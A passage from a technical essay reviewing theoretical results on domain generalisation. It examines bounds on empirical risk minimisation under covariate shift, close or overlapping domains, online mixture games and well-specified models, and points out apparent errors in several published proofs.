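The 2024 version also contains a slip in the part of Theorem 2 that is meant to hold with high probability for the dataset at hand. Its allowance for chance shrinks as the total number of pictures, $mn$, grows, but three domains are a small sample of domains however many pictures they contain. Suppose a class has only one model, so that both complexities are zero, and the model is always right in half of all domains and always wrong in the rest. Its transfer risk is 50 per cent. With three training domains, there is an even chance that it fails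 in at most one, which makes its training error at most 33 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, with 2,000 pictures per domain, the allowance is only about 9 points, so the bound falls below the true risk half the time. Li, Gouk and Hospedales include an extra term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which corrects this. Theorem 3 is unaffected because it needs only the result in expectation.

### Two hard cases

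To prove the lower bound, we only need to find problems in the covariate-shift set on which every algorithm does badly. Gouk and colleagues use two extreme kinds of problem.

In one case, all the domains are identical, so the domain labels carry no information and the learner faces an ordinary learning problem with $mn$ examples. A domain generalisation method can't do better here than the best ordinary algorithm.

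In the other case, each domain consists of a single labelled picture. A training set with $n=3$ and $m=2{,}000$ contains 2,000 copies of each of three pictures, so the learner has only three distinct labelled examples. The test domain is one more picture from the same source.

No use of the domain labels can help, because anyone with three ordinary examples could make the 2,000 copies of each and give them to the domain generalisation method. If the method learned well from the copies, then copying the examples and running the method would be an ordinary algorithm that learned equally well from three examples. So any limit on ordinary learning from $n$ examples also applies to domain generalisation from $n$ domains, regardless of $m$.

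Write $M_k$ for the minimax excess risk of ordinary learning from $k$ examples. An opponent who can choose either kind of problem can do at least as much damage as any weighted average of the two, and so for any weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 the minimax excess risk over covariate-shift problems satisfies

$$M\ge\gamma M_{mn}+(1-\gamma)M_n.$$

This is Lemma 1 of the paper. Both kinds of problem have to satisfy covariate shift. Identical domains always do, and single-picture domains do as long as no picture is labelled +1 in one domain and −1 in another, so the pictures in the hard case should all be different. The lower bound still applies if we also let the labelling vary between domains, because that larger set of problems includes these ones.

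### Why any learner fails on unseen pictures

The argument still requires a lower bound for ordinary learning, which Gouk and colleagues adapt from *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, Sridharan's (2012) doctoral thesis on the limits of learning algorithms.

Suppose there are six different pictures, each labelled by a fair coin toss. Each picture is a domain, and all six are equally likely to be drawn. The learner gets three draws, which may repeat. If $F$ can produce any labelling of the six, its best model makes no errors. The learner can memorise the labels it has seen, but the others are independent coin tosses, so any prediction about them is wrong half the time. Three draws leave about 58 per cent of the pictures unseen on average, so even the best learner has an average excess risk of about 29 percentage points.

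In general, for a learner with $k$ examples, use $2k$ pictures. Score a model by the fraction of pictures it labels correctly minus the fraction it labels incorrectly. Let $R^*_k$ be the largest empirical Rademacher complexity that $F$ has on any $k$ pictures. The best model in $F$ knows all the coin tosses, and on suitably chosen pictures its average score is $R^*_{2k}$, by the definition of Rademacher complexity. The learner scores zero on average on pictures it hasn't seen. On those it has seen, which are at most half of the total, it contributes at most $\tfrac12R^*_k$ to its overall score. The best model therefore leads by at least

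$$R^*_{2k}-\tfrac12R^*_k.$$

This is the lower bound on $M_k$ that Gouk and colleagues print as Theorem 9. They put it into Lemma 1 with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, once for $k=mn$ and once for $k=n$, and obtain Theorem 4:

$$M\ge\frac{R^*_{2mn}+R^*_{2n}}2-\frac{R^*_{mn}+R^*_n}4.$$

The bound subtracts one complexity from another, and the difference could be much smaller than either. Gouk and colleagues argue that a quantity of order $1/\sqrt n$ minus another of the same order is again of that order, which is not true in general. But if the complexity on $k$ pictures is $c/\sqrt k$ for some constant $c$, the difference is $(1/\sqrt2-1/2)\,c/\sqrt k$, or about $0.207\,c/\sqrt k$, which is still of order $1/\sqrt k$. Sridharan gives a more general argument. He applies the inequality repeatedly, at $k$, $k/2$, $k/4$ and so on, and shows that if the minimax excess risk fell as a faster power of $k$ than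 $1/\sqrt k$, the complexity would have to fall faster too.

Theorems 3 and 4 together show that, under covariate shift, ERM's excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$ on every problem, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better order.

### A missing factor of one half

In the argument above, the best model's lead is a difference in scores. A model that is right on a fraction $p$ of the pictures scores $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so a difference in error rates is half the difference in scores. Gouk and colleagues correctly include this factor of one half in the zero-one loss in equation 42 of their proof, but omit it in equation 43. Sridharan did not need the factor because he used a linear loss, which is minus the score.

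The six-picture example confirms this. Both complexities equal 1, so the printed formula gives an excess risk of $1-\tfrac12$, or 50 points, but a learner that memorises and guesses has an excess risk of only about 29 points. With the missing factor of one half restored, the formula gives 25 points, a little below the true figure because it assumes that all three draws are different. The printed theorem may still be true for some other reason, but this proof supports only half the stated bound.

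The correction changes how close the two bounds are. Suppose again that the complexity of the models on $k$ pictures is $c/\sqrt k$. Mohri proves that with zero-one loss, the complexity of the losses is half that of the models, and the upper bound becomes

$$c\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

The printed lower bound is about 0.104 times this quantity, and the corrected one is about 0.052 times it, so the upper bound is 9.7 times the printed lower bound and 19.3 times the corrected one. The rate is the same in both cases.

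Gouk and colleagues average the two hard cases, but the opponent is free to use only the harder one, in which each domain is a single picture. This choice corresponds to setting $\gamma=0$ in Lemma 1, and it recovers most of what the correction loses. With $n=3$ and $m=2{,}000$, the corrected ratio falls to 9.9.

### Equal rates are not equal performance

Gouk and colleagues describe the constants in the two bounds as relatively close, and conclude that nobody can substantially outperform ERM. The bounds differ by about a factor of ten, which is close by the standards of learning theory but large in practice. With $c=1$, three domains and 2,000 pictures in each, Theorem 3 guarantees that ERM's excess risk is at most 59 points, and the best version of the lower bound is 6 points. A new method that guaranteed an excess risk of at most 20 points would be consistent with both bounds. Most of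 the benchmark disputes are about differences of one to three points, which are far too small for these bounds to settle.

The gap between the bounds doesn't imply that a better method exists, because ERM may do much better than its upper bound. Suppose, for example, that the class has just two models, one that always answers "giraffe" and one that never does. Let each domain be a single picture, and let 68 per cent of all pictures show a giraffe. With three training domains, ERM picks whichever answer is right for at least two of them. It picks the worse model about 24 per cent of the time, and that model's error is 36 points higher, so the average excess risk is 8.7 points. No other percentage of giraffes makes the average noticeably larger. By symmetry between the two labels, no algorithm can have a better worst case on problems of this kind, so the whole gap between the upper bound of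 about 51 points and the corrected lower bound of about 3 comes from slack in the bounds. Nobody has calculated anything so precise for neural networks, so the theorems leave open whether another method could have a better constant.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales propose that anyone who claims a theoretical advantage over ERM should either prove faster convergence, "at least by an improved constant factor", or prove that the chosen class contains models that extrapolate to new domains without further data. They expect the second kind of proof to need assumptions, probably causal ones, about how the data arise.

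ERM's good rate does not hold in all of machine learning, either. Sridharan gives a convex optimisation problem that stochastic approximation can learn but ERM cannot. He also explains why this does not happen in ordinary classification, where ERM can learn any class that some algorithm can learn.

### A worst case over problems

In the hard problems used in the proof, each "style" is a single picture, and knowing its label doesn't help the learner predict the label of any other picture. PACS is very different, because a photo of a giraffe contains a good deal of information about what a drawn giraffe will look like.

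If a large neural network can fit any labelling of 600 pictures, we can repeat the coin-toss construction with 600 pictures instead of six. Three training domains reveal at most three labels, so no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below about 49.8 points, almost the same as guessing. On PACS, with three training styles, pooling with a ResNet-50 had an average error of about 14 per cent. The theorem correctly implies that all algorithms are nearly useless in the worst case for networks of this size, but that can't be why they tie on PACS.

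Even a mild restriction on the set of problems can change the rate. Mohri gives two lower bounds for ordinary learning in terms of $d$, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For any algorithm that learns from $k$ examples, there is some problem on which the excess risk exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{320k}}$$

with probability at least 1/64. If the opponent may choose only problems for which the class contains a perfect model, the corresponding bound is

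$$\frac{d-1}{32k},$$

with probability at least 1/100. With single-picture domains, $k$ is the number of domains. Going from three domains to twelve halves the first expression but divides the second by four.

ERM, too, can learn faster on easier problems. *Smoothness, Low-Noise and Fast Rates* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) proves that for smooth losses in a single domain, ERM's excess risk falls roughly as $1/k$ when the best model in the class has zero risk, and as $1/\sqrt k$ otherwise. The result does not apply directly to the zero-one loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and so isn't smooth. But it suggests that learning faster than the worst-case rate need not be due to a rival method.

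Gouk and colleagues reasonably defend worst-case analysis as a way to distinguish what a better algorithm can gain from what requires knowledge about a specific task. Many papers present their methods as general-purpose, and a method that works for every covariate-shift problem must also work for the hardest one. If it works only for some, its inventor should be able to say which. On this reading, the theorem mainly shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims a better rate, who must name an assumption beyond covariate shift.

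Restricting the opponent to covariate-shift problems is a weaker defence, because those problems still include the domains that the lower bound depends on, which consist of a single picture. The same paper's further theorems, for domains that are a limited distance apart or share the same possible inputs, are a better test of this defence.

In his thesis, Sridharan similarly distinguishes the number of examples needed to learn over all distributions from the number needed over a chosen family of them, because a researcher with prior knowledge may need a guarantee only for that family. Theorem 4's lower bound applies to a smaller family, such as one covering the ways real hospitals differ, only if that family also contains problems as hard as the ones in the proof.

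### Only the best single model in the class counts

The theorems bound only the distance from $f^*$, so they don't limit the gains from using a different class of models, such as networks with better pretraining, or from having information about the test domain.

The definition of minimax excess risk also requires the algorithm to return a member of $F$. Sridharan calls such an algorithm a proper learning rule. An ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks may not correspond to any single network in $F$. If it doesn't, the proof of Theorem 9 fails at the step that limits the learner's score on the pictures it has seen, because a model outside $F$ might fit those pictures better than any model in $F$.

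This probably does not get around the whole argument. Mohri's proof for the case with a perfect model relies only on points the learner has not seen. The labels there are random, so it doesn't matter what kind of model makes the prediction. With single-picture domains, an ensemble therefore still has an excess risk of at least order $1/n$ on some problem, though this is a weaker limit than $1/\sqrt n$.

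### The advice to regularise more strongly

Although the theorems compare algorithms, Gouk and colleagues base their practical advice on the upper bound. When a problem is known only to involve covariate shift, they recommend heavy regularisation, which restricts the model to simpler functions, for example by penalising large weights. Ordinary learning from 6,000 pictures involves a complexity term of order $1/\sqrt{6000}$. Learning from three domains of 2,000 pictures each adds a term of order $1/\sqrt3$, so complexity raises the bound far more.

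This can reverse the choice of model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best model in a simple class has a risk of 20 per cent, and the class has a complexity constant $c$ of 0.1. The best model in a richer class has a risk of 10 per cent, but that class has a constant of 0.5. The table shows the sum of the best model's risk and the upper bound on ERM's excess risk for each class.

| Training data | Guarantee for the simple class | Guarantee for the rich class |
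|---|---|---|
| 6,000 pictures, one domain, tested on the same domain | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 domains of 2,000 pictures, tested on a new domain | 25.9% | 39.5% |
| 48 domains of 125 pictures, tested on a new domain | 21.6% | 17.9% |

With three domains, the simple class has the better guarantee, even though its best model has twice the error rate of the rich class's best model. The rich class again has the better guarantee when the same total number of pictures comes from 48 domains. The right amount of regularisation therefore depends on the number of domains as well as the number of pictures.

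Gouk and colleagues also conclude that better regularisation for ordinary learning should automatically help on new domains, because the same kind of complexity governs both terms. Li, Gouk and Hospedales add that researchers should set regularisation strength by validating on domains held out from training. Validating on held-out pictures from the training domains underestimates transfer risk and tends to favour a model that is too complex. Their experiments support this advice, although in DomainBed leave-one-domain-out validation did worse on average, mostly because of Colored MNIST.

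The argument for heavy regularisation is weaker than the theorems behind it. It assumes that the model with the best guarantee also has the lowest risk, but a loose upper bound can exaggerate how much complexity raises the risk. In the example with two constant models, the guarantee was 51 points when the true worst case was 8.7. The DomainBed ablation is another reason for caution, since ERM did better there with the larger network. This doesn't refute the advice, because a network with more weights is not necessarily more complex in the Rademacher sense, and pretraining may steer it towards simpler functions. So a practitioner can't follow the advice just by choosing a smaller network.

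## Does the argument hold under other assumptions about how domains differ?

The covariate-shift theorem relies on domains that consist of a single picture, unlike any hospital or drawing style. Ruling out such domains might leave room for a better method. Several papers have tried other assumptions, and they mostly conclude that pooling, or a close variant of it, still has the best rate. Some of these conclusions are much better supported than others, and they depend heavily on whether the class of models contains the right answer.

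### Domains that are close together

Gouk and colleagues first limit how far apart two domains can be. They measure distance by taking a set $G$ of functions and finding the one whose average differs most between the domains:

$$d_G(P,P')=\sup_{g\in G}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[g]\big|.$$

The set $G$ must include the loss of every model in $F$, and no two domains may be more than $\sigma$ apart. (This $\sigma$ is a fixed number, unrelated to the coin tosses $\sigma_j$.) Then no model's error rate can differ by more than $\sigma$ between any two domains.

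The upper bound for ERM follows almost at once. The domain gap compares averages of these error rates, so it can't exceed $\sigma$ either. By Theorem 5 and its corollary, ERM's excess risk is at most

$$2R_{mn}+\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.05, new domains add at most 5 points to the bound, even with three training domains. They added 58 points in the general covariate-shift bound with a complexity constant of 1.

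For the lower bound, Theorem 6 dilutes the hard case from the earlier proof. Every domain now shows the same common picture with probability $1-\sigma$, and with probability $\sigma$ it shows a picture of its own whose label is a coin toss. Two such domains differ in only a fraction $\sigma$ of their content, so they are at most $\sigma$ apart. The learner soon knows the common picture, so only the coin tosses cause excess risk. It is therefore $\sigma$ times what it was before, and the printed theorem is

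$$M\ge\frac{R^*_{2mn}+\sigma R^*_{2n}}2-\frac{R^*_{mn}+\sigma R^*_n}4.$$

Gouk and colleagues argue that with few domains the complexities $R^*_n$ and $R^*_{2n}$ are close to 1, so the lower bound is close to $\sigma$ and nearly meets the upper bound. But the terms that involve $\sigma$ come to only $\sigma/2-\sigma/4=\sigma/4$, and including the factor of one half missing from Theorem 9 reduces this to $\sigma/8$.

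A direct calculation supports their conclusion better than their formula does. In the earlier example with 600 pictures and three training domains, no algorithm could guarantee an excess risk much below 1/2, so in the diluted version none can guarantee much below $\sigma/2$. With $\sigma=0.05$, this lower limit is 2.5 points and the upper bound is 5 points plus the example term, so a better algorithm could at most halve the part of the guarantee that comes from new domains.

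With many domains, however, the lower bound contains a term of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, while the general upper bound for ERM contains $1/\sqrt n$. Gouk and colleagues count these as the same rate because $\sigma$ doesn't change with $n$, but if $\sigma$ is 0.05 the two terms differ by a factor of 20. At least for a finite class of $N$ models, this is because the upper bound is loose. Each model's risk varies by at most $\sigma$ between domains, so a standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits the expected domain gap to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. ERM therefore benefits from similar domains as much as the lower bound allows.

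### When are domains close together?

Gouk and colleagues give two cases. In one, all domains are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. If one hospital's patients are 60 per cent adults and 40 per cent children, and another's are half and half, the distance between the hospitals is at most half the sum of the differences in these proportions, or 0.1. This bound requires that children at one hospital resemble children at the other.

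In the other case, the models' predictions don't depend on whatever varies between domains. This condition must hold for every model in $F$, including poor ones. If some network in the class can identify the hospital from the scan, it could be right at one hospital and wrong at another, and $\sigma$ could be close to 1. A learner can't avoid this problem by using the training data to search for invariant models, because the guarantee covers only a class chosen in advance.

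A small experiment by Gouk and colleagues shows how much the choice of model class can matter. They placed handwritten digits at 1,369 possible positions on a larger grid and treated each position as a domain. They then varied the number of training domains while keeping the total number of images fixed. A convolutional network, whose final averaging layer makes it ignore position, needed very few domains to approach its lowest error. A plain network without this built-in invariance needed many more.

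They then rotated a share of the images by an angle specific to each domain. As this share grew, the convolutional network needed more domains, because nothing in its design makes it ignore rotation. The plain network learned equally slowly at every share. Both networks used the same ordinary training, so the convolutional network's advantage came from its class of models.

### Domains that contain the same inputs

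Even when two domains are close, some inputs may occur in only one of them. Gouk and colleagues therefore try another restriction, under which no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another. If $\rho$ is 2 and a rare fracture appears in 2 per cent of one hospital's scans, it must appear in 1 to 4 per cent of every other hospital's.

Since a loss is never negative, a model's risk in a new domain is then at most $\rho$ times its risk in any training domain. Theorem 7 uses this to show that ERM's excess risk is at most

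$$2\rho R_{mn}+(\rho-1)\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat L_S(\hat f)\big],$$

where the last factor is ERM's average training error. For the lower bound, Theorem 8 uses only the earlier case of identical domains, so it is simply the limit on ordinary learning from $mn$ examples. Neither bound contains a $1/\sqrt n$ term, which suggests that a few domains might be enough.

The table shows the bounds for $\rho=2$, in percentage points. As in the earlier examples, the models' complexity on $k$ pictures is $1/\sqrt k$ and the losses have half that complexity. The lower bound includes the missing factor of one half.

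| Training pictures | Training error | Upper bound for ERM | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| 600,000 | 10% | 10.3 | 0.01 |
| 6,000 | 0% | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 600,000 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.01 |

With a training error of 10 per cent, the upper bound never falls below 10 points, while the lower bound goes to zero. The two shrink at the same rate only if the training error is close to zero. More training domains reduce the covariate-shift bound, which still applies here, but not the upper bound in Theorem 7. With 6,000 pictures, the covariate-shift bound becomes the smaller of the two only at about 80 domains.

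### Is the leftover error real?

The 10 points might come from a weakness in the proof, or ERM might really be unable to do better. An invented example suggests that both are partly true. Suppose the class has two models, one that misreads every child's scan and one that misreads every adult's. At some hospitals a third of the patients are children and at the others two thirds are, so $\rho$ is 2. If three quarters of hospitals treat mostly children, the model that misreads adults' scans is better by 17 points.

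With three training hospitals, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least two of them treat mostly adults. When that happens, ERM picks the worse model, which makes its average excess risk 2.6 points overall, however many scans each hospital supplies. But no rule for choosing between the two models has a better worst case than ERM across both this problem and its mirror image, in which most hospitals treat mostly adults.

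So every algorithm has some error here that more scans can't remove. Theorem 8 doesn't account for this error because each of the hard problems it uses contains only one domain. Theorem 7 is also very loose in this example, since it allows an excess risk of nearly 40 points. The large gap between the two theorems is therefore poor evidence that a better method exists.

Gouk and colleagues also say that ERM will find the best model given enough data from a single domain, if the class contains the true labelling function. Theorem 7 gives this result only when the labels are noise-free. If doctors mislabel 10 per cent of scans at random, even the right model has a training error of 10 per cent, and the leftover term is no longer zero.

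With noisy labels, a small change to the proof removes the need for a training error near zero. The changed proof multiplies by $\rho$ only the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best possible prediction for each input, rather than the whole error. Under covariate shift, the best prediction is the same in every domain, so this amount is never negative, and the excess risk of ERM is at most $2\rho R_{mn}$. The match does require a class that contains the best possible predictor.

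Zero training error isn't enough by itself, either. Gouk and colleagues point out that deep networks often fit their training data perfectly. But if a network could fit any labels on the 6,000 training pictures, $R_{mn}$ would be 1/2 and the upper bound would be 200 points, which guarantees nothing. So Theorem 7 is useful only for a class that can fit the real labels but not random ones.

### A repeated game against an opponent

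*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) replaces random draws of domains with an opponent, who chooses each test domain as a weighted combination of a fixed set of known domains. For interpolation, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so a test domain might be 30 per cent hospital A and 70 per cent hospital B. For extrapolation, the weights still add up to 1 but may go as low as $-\alpha$, so the opponent might take 1.5 times hospital A minus 0.5 times hospital B.

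In a single round, the opponent gains nothing from mixing domains. A model's risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the individual domains, so no mixture is worse than the worst single domain. If negative weights are allowed, the worst choice is still one of a few extreme weightings. A single round therefore can't show why extrapolation should be harder, and Rosenfeld and colleagues repeat the game for $T$ rounds for this reason.

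In round $t$ the learner chooses parameters $\beta_t$, the opponent chooses weights, and the learner pays $f_t(\beta_t)$, the expected loss on the resulting domain. The learner's regret is the total it has paid minus what the best single model would have paid over the same rounds:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model.

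The learner incurs exact expected losses and learns the whole function $f_t$ after each round, as if it had unlimited labelled data from every domain. The results therefore do not depend on $m$, the number of examples per domain. The learner also retrains after each test domain, which a hospital can do only if somebody labels its scans.

### Why ERM keeps up when the opponent interpolates

In this game, ERM means choosing the model with the lowest total loss over all the domains met so far, which online-learning researchers call "follow the leader". Its regret grows only as $\log T$ if the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

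To see why in a simple case, let the model be a single number, and let the loss be $\beta^2$ in one domain and $(\beta-1)^2$ in the other. The best model for any mixture of the two lies between 0 and 1, and ERM's model in each round is the average of the best models for past rounds. A new domain can move an average of $t$ numbers by at most $1/t$, and round $t$ also adds at most $1/t$ to the regret. Total regret is then at most $1+1/2+\dots+1/T$, which is 5.2 after 100 rounds and 7.5 after 1,000. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls from 0.052 to 0.0075.

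Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\log T$ rate, even if it knows all the original domains in advance. This is surprising because the opponent can only mix a few known losses, yet it can make regret grow at the same rate as an opponent who can choose any strongly convex loss. Their bound depends on how much the best model differs between domains. If one model is best in all of them, the bound is zero, and ERM finds that model after a single round.

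The constants are again far apart. After 100 rounds in the example with two domains, the general lower bound of $\ln T/32$ is 0.14, while ERM's guarantee is 5.2.

### What changes when the opponent extrapolates

Subtracting one convex loss from another can give a loss that isn't convex. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the losses $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\beta^2/(2\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, twice the first minus the second is $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which falls without limit as $\beta$ grows. They show that an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices can use this combination to force a regret of at least $T/2$ on any algorithm.

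This impossibility result has little bearing on real domains. At $\beta=2$, the combined loss is $-10$, but both original losses are squared errors, and no real domain could have a negative squared error. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that negative weights may not produce a probability distribution, and they treat the combination as a reweighting of risks. But the proof then lets the opponent choose a loss that no hospital or image style could produce.

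They also consider an opponent who must fix the whole sequence in advance. No algorithm can then guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$. The printed proof lets the underlying losses change from round to round, which the game doesn't allow, but an example with three fixed domains gives the same rate. In this example, subtracting the third domain's loss cancels the curvature of the other two and leaves a loss of either $\tfrac12+\beta$ or $\tfrac12-\beta$, with $\beta$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A coin toss decides which one the learner faces in each round, so the learner loses 1/2 per round on average whatever it does. In 100 tosses, however, the more common side comes up about 54 times on average, and the best fixed $\beta$ would have a total loss about 4 lower than the learner's. This gap grows as $\sqrt T$.

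A noisy form of ERM achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate. It adds a random linear term to the total past loss and minimises the sum. Without the noise, a tiny change in the total loss could make the learner jump between distant models, and an opponent who knew the algorithm could plan for each jump. The guarantee comes from earlier work by Suggala and Netrapalli on general non-convex losses.

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the statistical gap between interpolation and extrapolation as not too large. But regret grows as $\log T$ for interpolation and $\sqrt T$ for extrapolation. After 10,000 rounds, $\log T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, a difference that might matter in practice.

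### Why extrapolation is harder to compute

The guarantee for noisy ERM assumes that the learner can minimise a non-convex function, which may take an impractical amount of computing. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that any method whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ would also solve a notoriously hard problem, finding the size of the largest set of points in a network in which no two are joined by a line. In the chain A–B–C, for example, the answer is 2, because A and C are not joined.

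An old theorem shows that one divided by this number is the minimum of a quadratic function. For the chain, the minimum is 1/2. The function isn't convex in general, but it is a difference of two convex ones, so an extrapolating opponent can play it in every round. A learner with low regret would soon have an average loss close to the minimum, which would reveal roughly how large the set is. Even a rough estimate is NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find one for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness doesn't prove that the gap between the two tasks is exponential, though the paper calls it that.

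When the losses are convex, interpolation avoids the problem because the total loss is also convex. But the training loss of a neural network is already non-convex, so this division between easy and hard doesn't apply to the networks in DomainBed.

Despite their results, Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM often fails in practice, and they suggest that reweighting known domains may be the wrong way to model new ones. Reweighting photos and paintings, for example, changes the proportion of each but doesn't add any sketches. *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that when networks are trained on photos and paintings, how well they do on cartoons or sketches depends on how far these are from the training mixture. It also reports that for some new domains, more training data does not steadily reduce the error.

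### One training domain and a correct model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler setting with one training domain and one test domain. The goal is to use $m$ labelled examples from the training domain to find the model with the lowest loss on the test domain. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, so it is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss.

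They assume covariate shift and a well-specified class, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true label probabilities for every input. Once $m$ is large enough, and under some technical conditions, the excess risk is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{m},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test domains. They measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. The trace is large when the test domain depends heavily on a parameter that the training data barely determine.

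Suppose a linear model uses two unrelated features. In the training domain, one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 0.01, while in the test domain both have a variance of 1. The trace is $1/1+1/0.01=101$, compared with 2 if the domains matched, so learning under this shift takes about 50 times as many examples. Ge and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm, so no other method can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a constant factor. The bound is specific to the two domains, which makes it more informative than a worst case over all possible pairs.

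The result also holds when the density ratio is unbounded, as it is in this example if both features are normally distributed. Theorem 7 of Gouk and colleagues would then give no guarantee. A correct parametric model can extrapolate to inputs that were rare in training because the same few parameters determine its predictions for all inputs.

### When the model class is wrong

Ge and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood is no longer optimal when the model class doesn't contain the true model. In certain worst cases, it is better to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's probability in the test domain to its probability in the training domain, provided that this ratio is bounded.

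Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the models have the form $y=ax$, and the only inputs are 1 and 2. In the training domain 90 per cent of inputs are 1, and in the test domain 90 per cent are 2. With unlimited data, plain ERM gives $a=1.31$ and a mean squared error of 1.73 in the test domain. Reweighting multiplies the weight of examples at 2 by nine and divides the weight of those at 1 by nine, which gives $a=1.97$ and an error of 0.10. If the model class also contained $y=x^2$, both methods would find it, and the weights would only add noise.

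A domain generalisation method can't use these weights, because computing them requires knowing which inputs the test domain will contain. The result therefore doesn't provide an alternative to ERM for unseen domains. It does show why information about the test domain may help more than a cleverer use of the training data.

I am only partly convinced by Ge and colleagues' argument that well-specified models are increasingly realistic because modern networks can represent almost any relation. One of their conditions is that the training loss has a single local minimum, which is usually not true of neural networks. They also cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who study kernel methods, which choose from a much richer, infinite-dimensional class of functions. They prove that ERM can be suboptimal for these methods under covariate shift, even when the class contains the truth. When the density ratio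 is unbounded but has a finite second moment, a reweighted method with truncated weights is optimal. Large networks may be more like these rich classes than like a model with a few well-determined parameters.

### Two papers from 2026

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) reports a lower bound on error in new domains and finds that ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of it. ERM achieves this without any knowledge or estimate of how far the test domain is from the training domains. The paper offers this as an explanation for the DomainBed results.

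The abstract says that the finding holds "under some conditions" but doesn't state them, so we can't tell from it whether PACS or a group of hospitals would qualify. It also mentions a no-free-lunch theorem, which usually means a proof that no method does well on every problem. The logarithmic factor is another reason not to use the result to explain ties between methods. The natural logarithm of 6,000, for example, is 8.7, and a factor that size could hide a large difference in accuracy.

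*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gap between transfer risk and training error. The bound is smaller when the space of the network's internal features has higher curvature and when the domains are more alike in that space.

The paper doesn't change the case for ERM, since its main results include no lower bound and no comparison with other methods. It does avoid the error in Gouk and colleagues' high-probability bound, because the confidence term in its own bound has a separate part that shrinks as the number of domains grows.

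Whether curvature improves the guarantee is less clear. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of $n$ training domains changes a model's average risk by at most $1/n$. Wang and colleagues replace this simple limit with

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{n\,\mathrm{Inv}\,\sqrt K},$$

where $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature and $\mathrm{Inv}$ measures how alike the domains are. This is an improvement only if $\mathrm{Inv}\sqrt K$ is greater than about 2.8.

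In their experiments on PACS, higher curvature mostly went with a smaller gap, except when photos were the unseen style. But, as in TableShift, a smaller gap doesn't prove that accuracy on the unseen domain is higher.

### Where the results agree and differ

The table leaves out the two 2026 papers, since one doesn't state its conditions in the abstract and the other has no lower bound.

| Assumption about the test domain | Upper bound on excess risk or average regret | Does a lower bound match? |
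|---|---|---|
| At most $\sigma$ from every other domain | $1/\sqrt{mn}+\sigma$ for ERM | Within a factor of about two in the $\sigma$ term, with few domains |
| Same inputs, density ratio at most $\rho$ | $\rho/\sqrt{mn}+(\rho-1)\times$ training error for ERM | In rate, if training error is near zero or the class contains the best predictor |
| Mixture of known domains | $\log T/T$ per round for ERM | In rate |
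| Mixture with negative weights, fixed in advance | $1/\sqrt T$ per round for noisy ERM | In rate, ignoring computing time |
| Covariate shift from one training domain, correct parametric model | $\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/m$ for maximum likelihood | Up to a constant factor |

Like the covariate-shift theorem, all five results compare algorithms within a fixed class of models and do not rule out improvements by a constant factor. They differ in which data the learner needs. More examples from the same domains are enough when the class contains the correct model and the training data either cover the relevant inputs or determine the parameters that matter. When the class does not contain the correct model, the best model for the training domains may not be the best for a new domain, and the learner needs either more domains or knowledge of the test inputs.

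Gouk and colleagues and Ge and colleagues assume covariate shift throughout, so the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in every domain. In the game of Rosenfeld and colleagues, that relationship can change from domain to domain. ERM has low regret in that game, but regret is measured against the best single model, which may itself do badly when the labelling differs between domains.

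## How many training domains are needed, and what if every domain must be served well?

The best model for three training domains may be the wrong one for a fourth, so the obvious remedy is to collect more domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang (*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, 2024) attribute the poor results of all methods to having too few training domains. The seven DomainBed datasets have three to six domains each, so holding one out for testing leaves two to five for training.

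### One coin toss per domain

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound that applies to any algorithm, even one with unlimited labelled data from every training domain. In their hard problem, all domains contain the same inputs. Each input has a biased coin, which is tossed once in each domain to decide the input's label there. With unlimited data, the learner knows the result of every toss in the training domains, but to predict the labels in a new domain, it must also infer which way each coin is biased.

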